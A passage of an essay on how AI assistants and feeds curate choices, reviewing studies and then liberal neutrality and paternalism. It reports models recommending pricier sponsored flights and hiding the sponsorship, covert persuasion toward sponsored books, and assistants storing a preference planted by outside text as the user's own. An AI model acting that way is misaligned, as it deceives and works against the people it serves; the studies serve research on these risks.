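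Malthouse and colleagues measure prominence separately. A brand scores 1 for first place on a list, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, and 0 if it is absent. Its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of these scores. A brand that came first on 180 of the 240 lists and second on the other 60 would have an MRR of (180 + 30) ÷ 240 = 0.875. Among the drills, DeWalt had the highest MRR, and Bosch and Ryobi had lower MRRs even though they appeared on just as many lists.

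Popularity doesn't explain these results well. Cruises were the only category with much sign that the models favoured the brands people think of first, and even there Disney was almost absent. For drills and hiking jackets, the models tended to name premium brands. Across all categories, the best predictor of a brand's prominence was how often people searched for it on Google, followed by how much they discussed it online. Advertising spending added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for the other measures. These are correlations, and public interest in a brand could explain both the searches and the recommendations.

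The lists changed when the researchers described a shopper's needs. One request came from an imaginary person who watches YouTube tutorials and spends weekends building things, the kind of customer Craftsman aims for. Other requests borrowed language from the brands' marketing. The table gives the share of lists that included each brand.

| Request | Craftsman drills | L.L.Bean hiking jackets |
|---|---|---|
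| Product category only | 0% | 0% |
| Description of a shopper's needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Language from the brand's marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The models had learned something about both brands but seldom named them in response to ordinary requests. When a description of needs did produce Craftsman, the brand was usually well down the list. Its MRR was 0.108, and dividing this by 0.354 gives an average score of about 0.31 on the lists that included it, which is between third and fourth place. To get Craftsman reliably, a shopper would have had to repeat its marketing, and a shopper who could do that would probably already know the brand. Malthouse and colleagues chose these two brands because the models had left them out, so the figures may not be typical.

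### Asking the same question three times

People mostly use assistants through an app or website, where they may get different answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues submitted 117 real shopping questions three times each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. Google Search sometimes puts a generated summary, an AI Overview, above its results. They measured overlap by dividing the number of products two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, two lists of five with two products in common have an overlap of 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.

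| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between identical requests | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Answers that state a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Answers that call a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Answers that ask the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

The true overlaps are probably higher, because the researchers counted two spellings of one product's name as two products. Even so, ChatGPT's answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from Google's. ChatGPT was the least consistent of the three and by far the most likely to use the phrase "my pick". A user might therefore have received what sounded like a settled opinion, then a different one after asking again a few hours later.

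This is compatible with five drill brands that never changed, because the audit compared products, and a model could name DeWalt every time while varying the drill. The audited assistants could also search the web. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used OpenAI's interface for developers (the API), a search returned about 37 pages on average, and the answer cited about three, all from those returned. The record doesn't show which pages influenced the choice of products. For the same question, ChatGPT's website and the API had only 12 per cent of their displayed web domains in common, so the 240 drill lists may differ from what people see on the website.

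### Do people look at what the assistant named?

In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers, using data the people had agreed to share. The main analysis covers cases in which the assistant was the first to mention a store and the person hadn't visited it in the past week. On 44 per cent of the days when such a person opened a product page at that store, they viewed a product from the answer they had received. Some matches would occur by chance, since many people look at the same popular products. When the researchers substituted an answer that someone else had received to a similar request about the same store in the same month, the figure fell to 1.5 per cent.

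The 44 per cent figure excludes people who never opened a product page. For every 100 answers that named a specific product, only 2.07 led to a visit to its page within a day, compared with 0.02 in the same people's earlier weeks. Searches for the product's name were more common, rising from 0.4 to 9.3 per 100 answers. Most people therefore ignored the suggestion, at least for a day, but those who opened a product page often went straight to the suggested product.

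Iannelli and Ai did not assign the answers at random, so some people may already have wanted the product. That seems unlikely to explain most of the result, because shoppers had mentioned only 8 per cent of the matched products earlier in the conversation. The study counts visits, not purchases. Both researchers work for the company Scrunch AI and treat the size of the panel as commercially sensitive, which makes the results harder to check.

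### When a sponsor pays for a place

Companies value anything that steers people towards their products. Advertisements now appear inside Google's AI answers and ChatGPT, according to *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model in ChatGPT interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and an auction fills the sponsored places. OpenAI says that the ads are separate from ChatGPT's product results and that its partnerships don't influence those results.

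Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what could happen without such a separation. They asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or an assistant. They randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so choosing at random would have led to a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. "Correctly identified" is the share of the books each participant suspected of being promoted that actually were, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

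| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that moved sponsored books up | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that placed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant that also argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant that argued for them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The assistant in the second row described every book neutrally, so that row shows the effect of order alone. Moving from the search engine to this assistant added 4.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Persuasion added another 34.4 points, so almost nine-tenths of the total increase came from what the assistant said about the books rather than the order it put them in. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

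Selection can still matter, because shoppers cannot choose a book they never see, however well it is described. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it got back five books, one of them sponsored. The experiment varied the order of the books and their descriptions, but it did not test what happens when an assistant leaves out the sponsor's rivals.

Readers also seemed fairly content with the sponsored books. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in exchange for the book, about as many kept the book after persuasion as in the other conditions. Once they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points. But readers had judged the books after hearing the assistant undersell the alternatives, and most of them hadn't noticed. This weakens the argument that sponsorship is acceptable because readers got books they were happy with.

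### Twenty-three models and two flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models more discretion than Salvi and colleagues, who told their assistants to persuade. A customer asks for a flight, and the model knows of a cheap one and one that costs nearly twice as much, on an airline that pays the booking company a commission. The hidden instructions suggest favouring sponsoring airlines but don't insist on it. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a preference for particular airlines could not explain the results.

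Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 per cent. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to the two sides. They assumed that the customer's benefit from a flight is its value to her minus its price as a share of her wealth, and that the company earns a basic profit plus a commission. If the two flights differ only in price and commission, the log-odds that the model recommends the sponsored one are

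α + β × (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ × r × c₂

where c₁ is the price of the cheap flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. A higher β means that the model cares more about the customer, and a higher γ that it cares more about the company. The baseline α covers any leaning towards the sponsored flight that neither side's benefit explains.

If the flights cost $400 and $800, the term that β multiplies is −0.1 for a customer with $4,000 and −0.002 for one with $200,000. A model with a positive β will therefore recommend the expensive flight to the poorer customer less often. Most models responded to wealth in this way, but their response to the commission rate was less consistent. Almost all of them had a moderate to high baseline. Even when the customer could afford only the cheap flight, they recommended the expensive one 21 per cent of the time on average.

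The customer may not know about the employer's suggestion, even if following it is part of the models' job, as it would be for a human travel agent. In a second experiment, customers asked to book with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88 per cent of the time and usually didn't mention the sponsorship. Better instructions helped only some models. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act solely in the customer's interest, both generally recommended the sponsored flight even more often.

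### A preference for short answers

An assistant can also make a decision for the user when no sponsor is involved. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on twenty choices that depend on a person's own priorities, such as whether to take a train or a plane to Edinburgh with two young children. It checked whether each answer set out the trade-off or just picked an option. Each figure in the table comes from 40 answers.

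| What the assistant had saved about the user | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked for the user | DeepSeek V4 Pro picked for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0% | 0% |
| The user's own preference for short, simple answers | 38% | 33% |
| A preference for short answers without warnings, planted by outside text | 80% | 95% |

In the last row, the user had never expressed the preference. The assistant had taken it from material it was summarising and saved it as the user's own. The other three models chose for the user less often, and GPT-6 Luna hardly ever did.

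The middle row is less dramatic but probably more relevant to everyday use. Someone who asks for short answers wants to read less, but hasn't necessarily asked the assistant to decide for them. When that preference was saved, Gemini recommended the train because it has a smaller carbon footprint and is usually easier with young children. A parent who cares most about arriving before bedtime might have chosen the plane. A short answer could have mentioned both considerations and left the choice to the parent. Cahyono also had models list the essential points before reading the user's profile. This cut DeepSeek's rate from 60 to 15 per cent in a test where the user also asked the assistant to keep things simple.

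### A consistent adviser can misread the menu

Besides favouring some options over others, an assistant may misunderstand which options are available. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an adviser with a fixed ranking of all options. The user presents a menu S, the adviser interprets it as a possibly different menu I(S), and it names the option it ranks highest in I(S). The only restriction is that adding options to the real menu never removes any from the adviser's version.

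Suppose an assistant ranks a thriller above the documentary and the documentary above the language lesson, but reads Ana's list one row off. It takes the thriller for the documentary, the documentary for the lesson and the lesson for the thriller. This is one of Kops and Tsakas's examples with Ana's options filled in:

| Ana's menu | What the assistant takes it to be | What it names | On her menu? |
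|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller, documentary | Documentary, lesson | Documentary | Yes |
| Documentary, lesson | Lesson, thriller | Thriller | No |
| Thriller, lesson | Documentary, thriller | Thriller | Yes |
| All three | All three | Thriller | Yes |

The assistant applies the same ranking every time, yet it once names an option that isn't available. It also looks inconsistent, because it prefers the documentary to the thriller in the first row and the reverse in the last. To fix this, the assistant needs to read the list correctly rather than learn different preferences.

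Kops and Tsakas prove that one can test whether a series of recommendations could have come from a fixed ranking and a misreading of this kind. But the test may not reveal the whole ranking. If an assistant never names the language lesson, whatever the menu, it may rank the lesson last, or it may rank the lesson first but always misread the menu as leaving it out. In the second case, its suggestions could match Ana's wishes perfectly today, but it could start recommending the lesson every night once an engineer fixed the misreading.

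The theory assumes that the adviser always gives the same answer to the same menu, which real assistants don't. Some may not have a stable ranking. Hallak and colleagues showed models two cars, their own earlier recommendation and one that people had mentioned online, and then swapped the order. In 25.6 per cent of trials, the small model Llama-8B chose whichever car came first both times, so the order decided the recommendation. The theory also requires a menu that can be misread, and there is none when Ana just asks for ideas.

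### For the user, for a payer, or by no one in particular

When an assistant names five options, it may be unclear whose judgment the choice reflects. One way to find out is to change one thing at a time and see whether the list changes.

| Judgment | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | Her needs | Craftsman goes from none of 240 lists to 85 |
| For a payer | Who pays | Models favour whichever airline is the sponsor in that trial |
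| By no one in particular | The training text, or nothing at all | The same five drill brands fill every list, or ChatGPT's products change when someone repeats a question |

An assistant can pass the first test without working for the user, since a good salesman also pays attention to the customer. In the flight experiment, models recommended the more expensive flight to well-off customers 64 per cent of the time and to poorer ones 49 per cent of the time. They used the customer's circumstances partly to decide how far to serve the company. The assistants with a planted preference had the opposite problem, because they followed what they had recorded as the user's wishes, but the record was wrong.

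Responsibility for the drill lists is harder to assign. As far as the study shows, nobody at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic decided that Craftsman drills aren't worth buying. The companies chose the training text and methods, but probably without knowing which brands would benefit, like managers who tell an algorithm to maximise retention. Once they know from an audit that five brands fill every list, they are also making a decision if they change nothing.

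Kapoor and colleagues propose agents that serve only the user. Such agents would address the payer's influence, but they would not necessarily offer a wider choice of drills, because no brand had paid to be on those lists.

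## Can any curation do without a substantive theory of the good?

Even an agent that served only Ana would have three places to fill, and would need some reason to fill them one way and not another. Someone can accept that curation affects different ways of life unequally, and that it needs an evaluative standard, meaning something that counts as a reason to show one item and not another, without accepting that it needs a substantive theory of the good. Such a theory ranks ways of life, at least partially, and might put learning above gambling whatever anyone wants. Concluding that all curation depends on a theory of how people should live confuses this third, stronger claim with the first two.

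### Neutral in aim, justification and effect

The claim about unequal effects has a long history in political philosophy, in debates over whether the state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of the good life. John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin defended neutrality. Joseph Raz and George Sher attacked it, and Richard Arneson called one of his essays on the subject an "autopsy". Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes neutrality of aim, of justification and of effect. These concern, respectively, a curator's intentions, its reasons, and how rival ideas of the good fare as a result. Patten adds that effects have to be measured against some baseline, and that a further policy can offset an unequal effect.

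A lottery can be neutral in aim and justification without being neutral in effect. Suppose a curator draws Ana's three items at random from the six available because every film-maker deserves the same chance. The curator isn't trying to promote thrillers, and fairness to film-makers is not an opinion about what is worth watching. But three of the six items are thrillers, so a viewer who wants a thriller will find at least one in 19 of the 20 possible draws, while a viewer who wants the documentary will find it in only 10.

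Liberals don't usually regard unequal effects as a defect. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, defended neutrality against the charge that it favours individualistic ways of life. Following Kymlicka, Patten notes that even basic freedoms have unequal effects, since boring or unpopular ways of life do worse when people are free to leave them. Rawls also thought it was not feasible to give every way of life the same influence. According to Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, most prominent defenders of neutrality mean neutrality of justification.

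A policy's effects can still matter to its justification. Lowry reports Michael Pendlebury's objection that when a policy disadvantages a group, its members may reasonably find even a neutral argument for it less convincing. People who make local documentaries might feel this way about the lottery. Their complaint could be a good reason to change the lottery, even though the curator would not have judged documentaries to be worth less.

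Patten has the opposite worry, that neutrality of aim and justification is too easy to achieve. A government could make the majority's religion official to strengthen the state's authority, without any view about whether the religion is true. A platform could similarly put one religion's sermons first because its members spend the most time in the app. Most people would not call either policy neutral.

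He therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival ideas of the good equally. If a town lets any group book its sports field, it treats softball and cricket players equally, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. In a feed, the equivalent of the field might be places on the screen, of which Ana has twelve over four evenings. The curator could give three each to thrillers, the documentary, the lesson and poker, or could give the thrillers six by counting single items instead of kinds. Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, argues that the best way to honour a commitment to neutrality is to keep some role for pure counting.

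*Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) gives a different definition of neutrality, on which a search engine is neutral if relevance is the only value that affects its ranking. An operator that moves its own services up the page, as the EU fined Google for doing, fails this test, and so would one that reordered results to prevent a war. The test works best when a query shows what the results should be relevant to. If Ana searches for films about her home town, the documentary is relevant and the thrillers probably aren't. When she opens a feed without searching for anything, somebody has to decide whether relevance means fitting her habits or her plans.

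### Does every selection presuppose a substantive theory?

Those who think all curation needs a substantive theory of the good can argue that selecting things for people would be pointless without a view of what is worth having. On this view, a curator who shows people what they want must think it is good for them to get it, and one who offers them variety must think variety is good.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a curator can't find out what people prefer without a theory of value. The 10,681 films in Dean and colleagues' study alone form about 57 million pairs, so the curator can't ask Ana to compare them all and has to choose a few questions. To learn whether she values integrity, for example, the curator might ask whether she would tell a hurtful truth or keep a promise under pressure, but choosing those questions requires already knowing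 what integrity is.

This shows that the curator needs a theory of what values are, but not a view about which values are best. Similarly, a pollster has to know what a political party is before asking people how they will vote, but doesn't have to support one.

A standard also doesn't have to concern what makes a life go well. The lottery's standard was fairness to the people who made the items. Philosophers often distinguish the right, which concerns how we should treat one another, from the good, and a curator can rely on the first without ranking ways of life. The curator could also show Ana what she wants because she is entitled to run her own evening, just as a waiter can bring a customer the steak he ordered without believing it is good for him.

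The idea that every selection depends on a substantive theory seems to get much of its appeal from arguments for weaker claims:

| Argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A screen has room for only a few items, and feeds sorted by date or by engagement both favour some kinds | Unequal effects |
| Designers rank by a criterion because they think it bears on what to show | An evaluative standard |
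| Anyone who compares variety has to decide which similarities matter | An evaluative standard or an arbitrary choice |
| Anyone who asks about preferences has to know what to ask | A theory of what values are |

None of these arguments shows that a curator needs a ranking of ways of life. A curator does need one to put the language lesson above the poker table for Ana's own good when she disagrees and would still disagree after thinking it over, but many curators never try to do that.

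### What Rawls's primary goods can exclude

A more modest position is that a thin theory of the good is enough. To develop his, Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, social position or plans of life. To give them a basis for choosing, he assumed they would want more rather than less of certain primary goods. The table lists these goods as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, and adds an example of something a curator might exclude to protect each one.

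| Primary good | What a curator might exclude |
|---|---|
| Rights and liberties | A group that blackmails members who try to leave |
| Opportunities | A fake job offer |
| Income and wealth | A rigged poker table |
| Social bases of self-respect | A channel that harasses people of Ana's religion |

People with very different plans could accept all of these exclusions, so a thin theory suits moderation well, but it is much less useful for ranking. If the curator treats the thrillers as interchangeable, removing poker reduces Ana's possible slates from eight to four. She might see three thrillers, two thrillers and the documentary, two thrillers and the lesson, or one of each. Nothing on Rawls's list is a clear reason to prefer any of these slates.

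The fact that a second language could help Ana get a better job isn't a decisive reason to recommend the lesson. Rawls didn't think primary goods were worth seeking for their own sake, and a pleasant evening is one of the things people want money for. A curator who treated better job prospects as decisive would always recommend a bookkeeping course over a film.

Even as means, primary goods may not suit everyone. Rawls first described them as things that "normally have a use whatever a person's plan of life". Critics replied that some of these goods are useless for some plans. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty, for instance, may have no use for a higher income. Thomas Nagel objected that the thought experiment itself assumes an individualistic idea of the good life.

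Rawls later based the goods instead on what people need as free and equal citizens who can form and revise their plans and act justly. This makes the list easier to defend but even less helpful for deciding what Ana's screen should show, because her standing as a free and equal citizen is the same whether she watches a documentary or takes a language lesson.

A defender of the thin theory could accept all this and let a lottery or Ana's clicks decide among the four remaining slates. That would avoid ranking ways of life, but the thin theory would then need a second rule, which would determine most of the selection.

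### What Ana would choose on reflection

Alternatively, the curator might only need to judge what Ana would consider good. The documentary would then rank above the lesson if Ana would rank it higher, even if the curator disagreed. Since Ana may be tired or badly informed when she clicks, the curator considers what she would think if she were rested and better informed. The curator must then decide which of her attitudes count and how far to improve on them.

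A user's desires, judgments and long-term plans can each support a different set of recommendations. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a test proposed by the philosopher John Christman. He asks whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected at length, and without distortion, on the value and how she acquired it. She would be alienated from it if she could not fit it into an acceptable story of who she has been over time.

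Suppose Ana believes that languages aren't for her. She might disown the belief if she realised that it came from a teacher who laughed at her accent, but she would probably keep it if it came from a term of Spanish that bored her, even though her clicks could be the same in both cases.

Rubel and colleagues also discuss adaptive preferences, which people form in response to limited opportunities. In one example, a boss finds an employee so useful that he keeps promoting others instead, and the employee comes to think management jobs are unattractive anyway. Similarly, if a feed never showed Ana a local film, she might eventually stop wanting one, and a curator who followed her current wishes would keep leaving local films out.

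The further the curator idealises her, the less she resembles the person holding the phone:

| The Ana whose judgment counts | What she might think | Slate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tonight | She likes thrillers and her home town | Two thrillers, documentary |
| Ana after ten minutes of each item | The thrillers are alike and the lesson is fun | Thriller, documentary, lesson |
| Ana after a year of language lessons | She misses them when she skips one | Lesson, documentary, thriller |
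| Ana after a year of poker | She enjoys the game and her new friends there | Poker, thriller, documentary |
| Ana with full information | She knows how the films end and already speaks the language | Nothing on the list |

The last row raises a difficulty, because someone who knew everything about every item would have little reason to choose any of them. The curator can avoid this by asking what the informed Ana would want the actual Ana to see. But the informed Ana might recommend language lessons if she had spent a year taking them, or poker if she had spent the year playing it. A curator who trusts the Ana who took lessons, on the grounds that languages are more worthwhile than poker, is relying on a substantive theory of the good.

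Edelman and colleagues ask what counts as "full information", and argue that corrections of this kind always depend on judgments about flourishing and authenticity that can't be derived from preferences alone. They are right that the curator needs standards from outside a person's preferences, but many of these are standards of clear thinking, such as being awake, having true beliefs and not having been deceived, which don't rank ways of life. The curator is more likely to rank ways of life when the idealisation changes what Ana cares about, as a year of lessons might.

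A curator can therefore defer to Ana without a substantive theory by correcting only her plain mistakes, but this leaves her with tastes she has never had a chance to question. Going further means guessing what she would want after, say, a year of reflection. That guess is hard to check because she hasn't done the reflecting, and a curator who is unsure may substitute their own opinion.

### A grammar for values

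Edelman and colleagues think better models of value could help. They object to systems that reduce what people care about to a ranking of preferences, because the ranking doesn't record why someone prefers one thing to another. Plain text has a different weakness, which is ambiguity. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

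One proposal is to use thick models of value, which specify what can count as a value and how values relate to each other. A grammar similarly limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what people should say. Proponents hope such a model could distinguish a lasting value from a fad or an addiction without imposing a single vision of a good life.

Their main example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, which defines values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely a means to something else. A language model interviewed people about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some first wanted it to tell her not to, citing the Bible. On reflection, they named considerations such as whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following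 one value rather than another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

An interviewer might ask Ana about an evening she was glad to have spent. If she said it made her feel close to the people she grew up with, the curator would have a reason to show her the documentary. If those people spoke another language, her answer might also be a reason to show her the lesson. The curator would not have to decide in either case whether documentaries are better than lessons.

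The approach also gives a partial answer to the problem of the two years. Edelman and colleagues suggest that one sign of an improvement in someone's values is that the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. If Ana's year of poker had appealed to her mainly because she wrongly thought she was winning, she could recognise the error herself. The test is less useful if she came to love the game.

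However, this grammar restricts what people can say. Edelman and colleagues say an interviewer should exclude "acquiring wealth," for example, because it is only a means. Yet some participants in Kolluri and colleagues' X experiment wanted to see more about accumulating wealth, and a few of them may enjoy it for its own sake. A system that did not record this as a value would rely on a contested judgment about what can make a life worthwhile.

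Moral Graph Elicitation also ranks values, although the participants do the ranking, and only for particular situations. If a platform used the graph to fill Ana's screen, she would be following other people's views about what is wise. The participants found the procedure fair, but that doesn't show that their views would be right for her. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

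### Letting curators compete

A platform could let many curators apply their own standards instead of looking for one acceptable standard. Bluesky's custom feeds work this way, and so does middleware, which is software from outside companies that filters or ranks a platform's posts for its users. A church could run one feed and a film club another, each with firm opinions about what is worth watching, and Bluesky would not have to decide which was right. This approach resembles what Patten calls the privatization strategy, in which the state sets general rules and otherwise leaves people to pursue their own ideas of the good, for example through a market.

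Ana could get the documentary from a local historian's feed and the lesson from a language teacher's. Both feeds would depend on someone's judgment, but she would choose whose, and could leave if she stopped trusting it. These feeds would also offer more than a control panel usually does, because the historian may know about films she would never have thought to request.

Competition doesn't serve all tastes equally, though. Patten notes that people with unusual tastes may find them hard to satisfy in a market even if they have a fair share of money to spend. Suppose a feed costs $600 a month to run and subscribers pay $2 each, so it needs 300 subscribers. If Ana's home town has 5,000 people and 1 per cent of them subscribe to a feed about the town, it gets only 50 subscribers and can't cover its costs. A thriller feed could draw its 300 subscribers from all over the world.

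The platform could subsidise small feeds, much as a town that builds a skateboard park might also provide a skating rink and squash courts for people with other interests. Patten calls this evenhandedness. But the platform would have to decide which feeds were comparable and how much help each should get.

A platform that lets users choose a curator also has to decide how they find one and what they see until they do. If most people kept the default, as most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' X experiment did, the platform's selection would still determine what they saw. The platform could avoid a default by making every new user choose from a shuffled list, but many would probably pick one of the first names and so receive one curator's theory of the good more or less by chance.

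A platform with competing curators can therefore avoid ranking ways of life, since it needs only rules about matters such as safety and fair placement. Curation as a whole avoids such a ranking only if none of the curators relies on one, as when they all sort by clicks. If Ana picks the church's feed, what she sees depends on a very substantive theory of the good, and that may be why she picked it.

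### The cost of not judging worth

Perfectionists can accept that curators can avoid ranking ways of life and still think they sometimes should rank them. Suppose two slates appeal to Ana equally but one is more worthwhile, a case like those Wall considers in *Autonomy and Options*. A curator who ignores worth has no reason to prefer either slate, and if they toss a coin, Ana gets the worse one half the time. If the curator's opinions about worth are right in 60 per cent of such cases, following them means she gets the worse slate 40 per cent of the time.

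The calculation assumes that one slate is better and that the curator's opinions are more reliable than a coin toss, and either assumption could be wrong. Wall, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, thinks people express their individuality through how they combine good things that can't be ranked. If the documentary and the lesson can't be ranked, Ana loses nothing if a coin decides. The argument is stronger when one of the options is a poker table that tempts her away from her own plans, or a fifth hour of clips that she will regret by morning.

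According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz also argues that valuable ways of life need political support, and that strict neutrality would threaten the survival of much that people cherish in their culture. Raz was writing about the state, but feeds could pose a similar threat over many years if local film-makers gave up because no ranking rule ever favoured them.

Liberals reply that acting on contested judgments of worth fails to respect the people who disagree. Charles Larmore holds that respecting someone as a person who can reason means relying on political principles that are as justifiable to her as to us. Martha Nussbaum argues that people's beliefs about the good are so central to their search for meaning that when a government denigrates those beliefs, it suggests that the people who hold them are worth less than other citizens.

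Perfectionists answer that people can change their minds. A state that favours one way of life can respect those who disagree by explaining its reasons and leaving them free to object. A curator who quietly moved thrillers down Ana's feed would fail even this undemanding standard. If a note explained that the lesson came first because the curator thinks learning is a better use of an evening, Ana might be annoyed, but she could dispute the reason or turn the ranking off.

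The liberal reply also has more force for some commitments than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes commitments that are central to a person's sense of who she is from peripheral ones. Ana's liking for thrillers is probably peripheral. A devout user would have a much stronger complaint if a curator buried religious services because they seemed worthless. Other arguments for neutrality are harder to apply to a feed. As *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* explains, Gerald Gaus's argument starts from the premise that unjustified coercion is wrong, and nobody is forcing Ana to watch anything.

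Wall has proposed a restricted principle of neutrality that perfectionists could accept. If reason cannot rank two ideals of the good and both have followers in a society, the state should support them even-handedly, but it may still favour good ways of life over bad ones. A curator who applied this principle to Ana's screen would treat the documentary and the lesson alike, perhaps by alternating them, and would leave out poker if it really is a worse way to spend an evening. The curator would not need a complete ranking, but would still have to judge which options deserve equal treatment.

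## May a curator promote the values it thinks best?

A curator may be right that a language lesson would be a better use of Ana's evening than poker, but being right about what is good for someone doesn't always give the curator the authority to bring it about. For example, Ana's neighbour may be right that she should go to bed earlier, but isn't entitled to switch off her lights.

### The cafeteria director

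One well-known defence of steering people is that there is no real alternative. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein imagine a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. She could arrange it in the way she thinks best for the customers, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend the last two. Customers can still take a dessert if she puts the fruit first, so she isn't forcing them to do anything.

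Default settings have similar effects. In one study of pension plans, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent when employers enrolled everyone who didn't opt out. Thaler and Sunstein point out that requiring employees to choose for themselves is also a policy, and that many employees would rather not choose.

Like the cafeteria, a feed has to put something first, and Ana can scroll past it. However, the argument uses two meanings of paternalism. Thaler and Sunstein define a policy as paternalistic if someone selects it with the goal of making the people it affects better off. Later they write that paternalism "in the form of effects on individual choices" is often unavoidable. Even if those effects are unavoidable, the goal is not, since a director who puts out dishes in the order they leave the kitchen affects what people eat without trying to improve their diet.

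She could also put the most popular dishes first, give each supplier a turn, or ask the customers. Putting fruit first may still be the best choice, but she needs a reason beyond the fact that something has to come first.

Ideally, Thaler and Sunstein would have planners compare the costs and benefits of each arrangement. Where that isn't possible, they suggest following what most people would choose if they had to, making people choose, or picking the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. The last is a poor guide for feeds, because people who keep a default may like it or may never have got round to changing it. Thaler and Sunstein think inertia may be the main reason defaults are so powerful.

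### From unavoidable influence to deliberate steering

In passages quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that where shaping people's choices is unavoidable, it must be permissible. But they add that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if chance would have influenced people just as much. Someone walking through a packed train can't avoid brushing against passengers, but that doesn't entitle them to push passengers towards the seats they think best.

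Hausman and Welch are mainly concerned with people's control over their own thinking. They imagine a government that makes television stations flash the message "Brush your teeth!" too briefly for viewers to notice. They think this might, if it worked, threaten liberty more than a law requiring seat belts does. A driver who resents the law at least knows why she is wearing the belt. Ana's feed is somewhere between these two cases, because she can see that the lesson is at the top but not why it is there or what it replaced.

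They object less to measures that counteract a weakness without favouring an option, such as a cooling-off period after a purchase. A feed could similarly pause after an hour and ask Ana what she would like to do next.

Calculated and accidental influence are harder to tell apart once a curator has measured the effects. The cafeteria director now knows that putting fruit first changes what people eat. She can still choose an order for another reason, such as shorter queues, but if it harms people's health, she can no longer call the harm an accident. Hausman and Welch's distinction therefore seems to be a reason for caution about steering, not for ignoring its effects.

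Another objection is that the user may have no existing preference for the curator to follow. Thaler and Sunstein later wrote that they wanted to make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) discusses a reply by the economist Robert Sugden and others, who argue that this approach treats each inconsistent human being as if a perfectly rational one with settled preferences were trapped inside. Yet the research behind nudging suggests that people often form their preferences while choosing. If Ana had no view about thrillers and lessons until one of them appeared at the top of her screen, the curator had no hidden preference to respect. She might also be content afterwards whichever came first, so her approval wouldn't show that the curator had chosen well.

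Hausman proposes relying on general rules of prudence. Displaying healthy food prominently will do little harm and probably benefit many people, even if nobody can say which ones. Similarly, a video service might have a rule against automatically starting another episode at three in the morning. That rule doesn't require guesses about Ana's true self, though it assumes that sleep is good for her. Such rules cover only a small part of curation, since no widely accepted rule of prudence ranks documentaries above thrillers.

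### Five rankings over six months

Researchers have also tested feeds designed to improve society, a different aim from helping the user. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test, which used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people in the United States to one of five new rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own. The test ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the presidential election.

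They hoped to reduce affective polarisation, the tendency to like one's own party and dislike the other. Their index combined how warmly people felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100, with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The table gives effects in standard deviations. A negative number means less polarisation in the first column of results and worse experiences on the platforms in the second. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

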